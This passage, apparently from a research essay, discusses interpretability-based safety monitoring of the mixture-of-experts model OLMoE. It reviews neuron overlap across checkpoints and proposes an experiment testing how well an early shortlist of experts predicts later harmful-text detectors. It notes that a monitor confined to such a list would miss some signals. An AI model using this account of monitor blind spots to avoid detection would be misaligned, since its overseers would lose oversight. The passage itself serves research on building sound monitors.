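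She should also look beyond the experts. Wang and colleagues found a 26.7 percent overlap between OLMoE's most important attention neurons at steps 100,000 and 300,000, about twice the overlap for its expert neurons. Attention may therefore offer more lasting reference points. Marbut and colleagues also found that part of the refusal signal lies outside the experts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and a monitor limited to a few well-behaved experts would clearly carry that risk.

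Researchers could measure the value of a shortlist with OLMoE's existing checkpoints. They would choose 174 experts at step 50,000 by how well their neurons distinguish harmful from harmless text, and publish the list before examining later checkpoints. At the end of pre-training, they would repeat the selection and count how many of the new top 174 were on the original list. A random list would contain about 17 percent of them. If the early list contained 60 percent, it would be a good guide to where to look first, but a monitor confined to it would still miss 40 percent of the final top 174.
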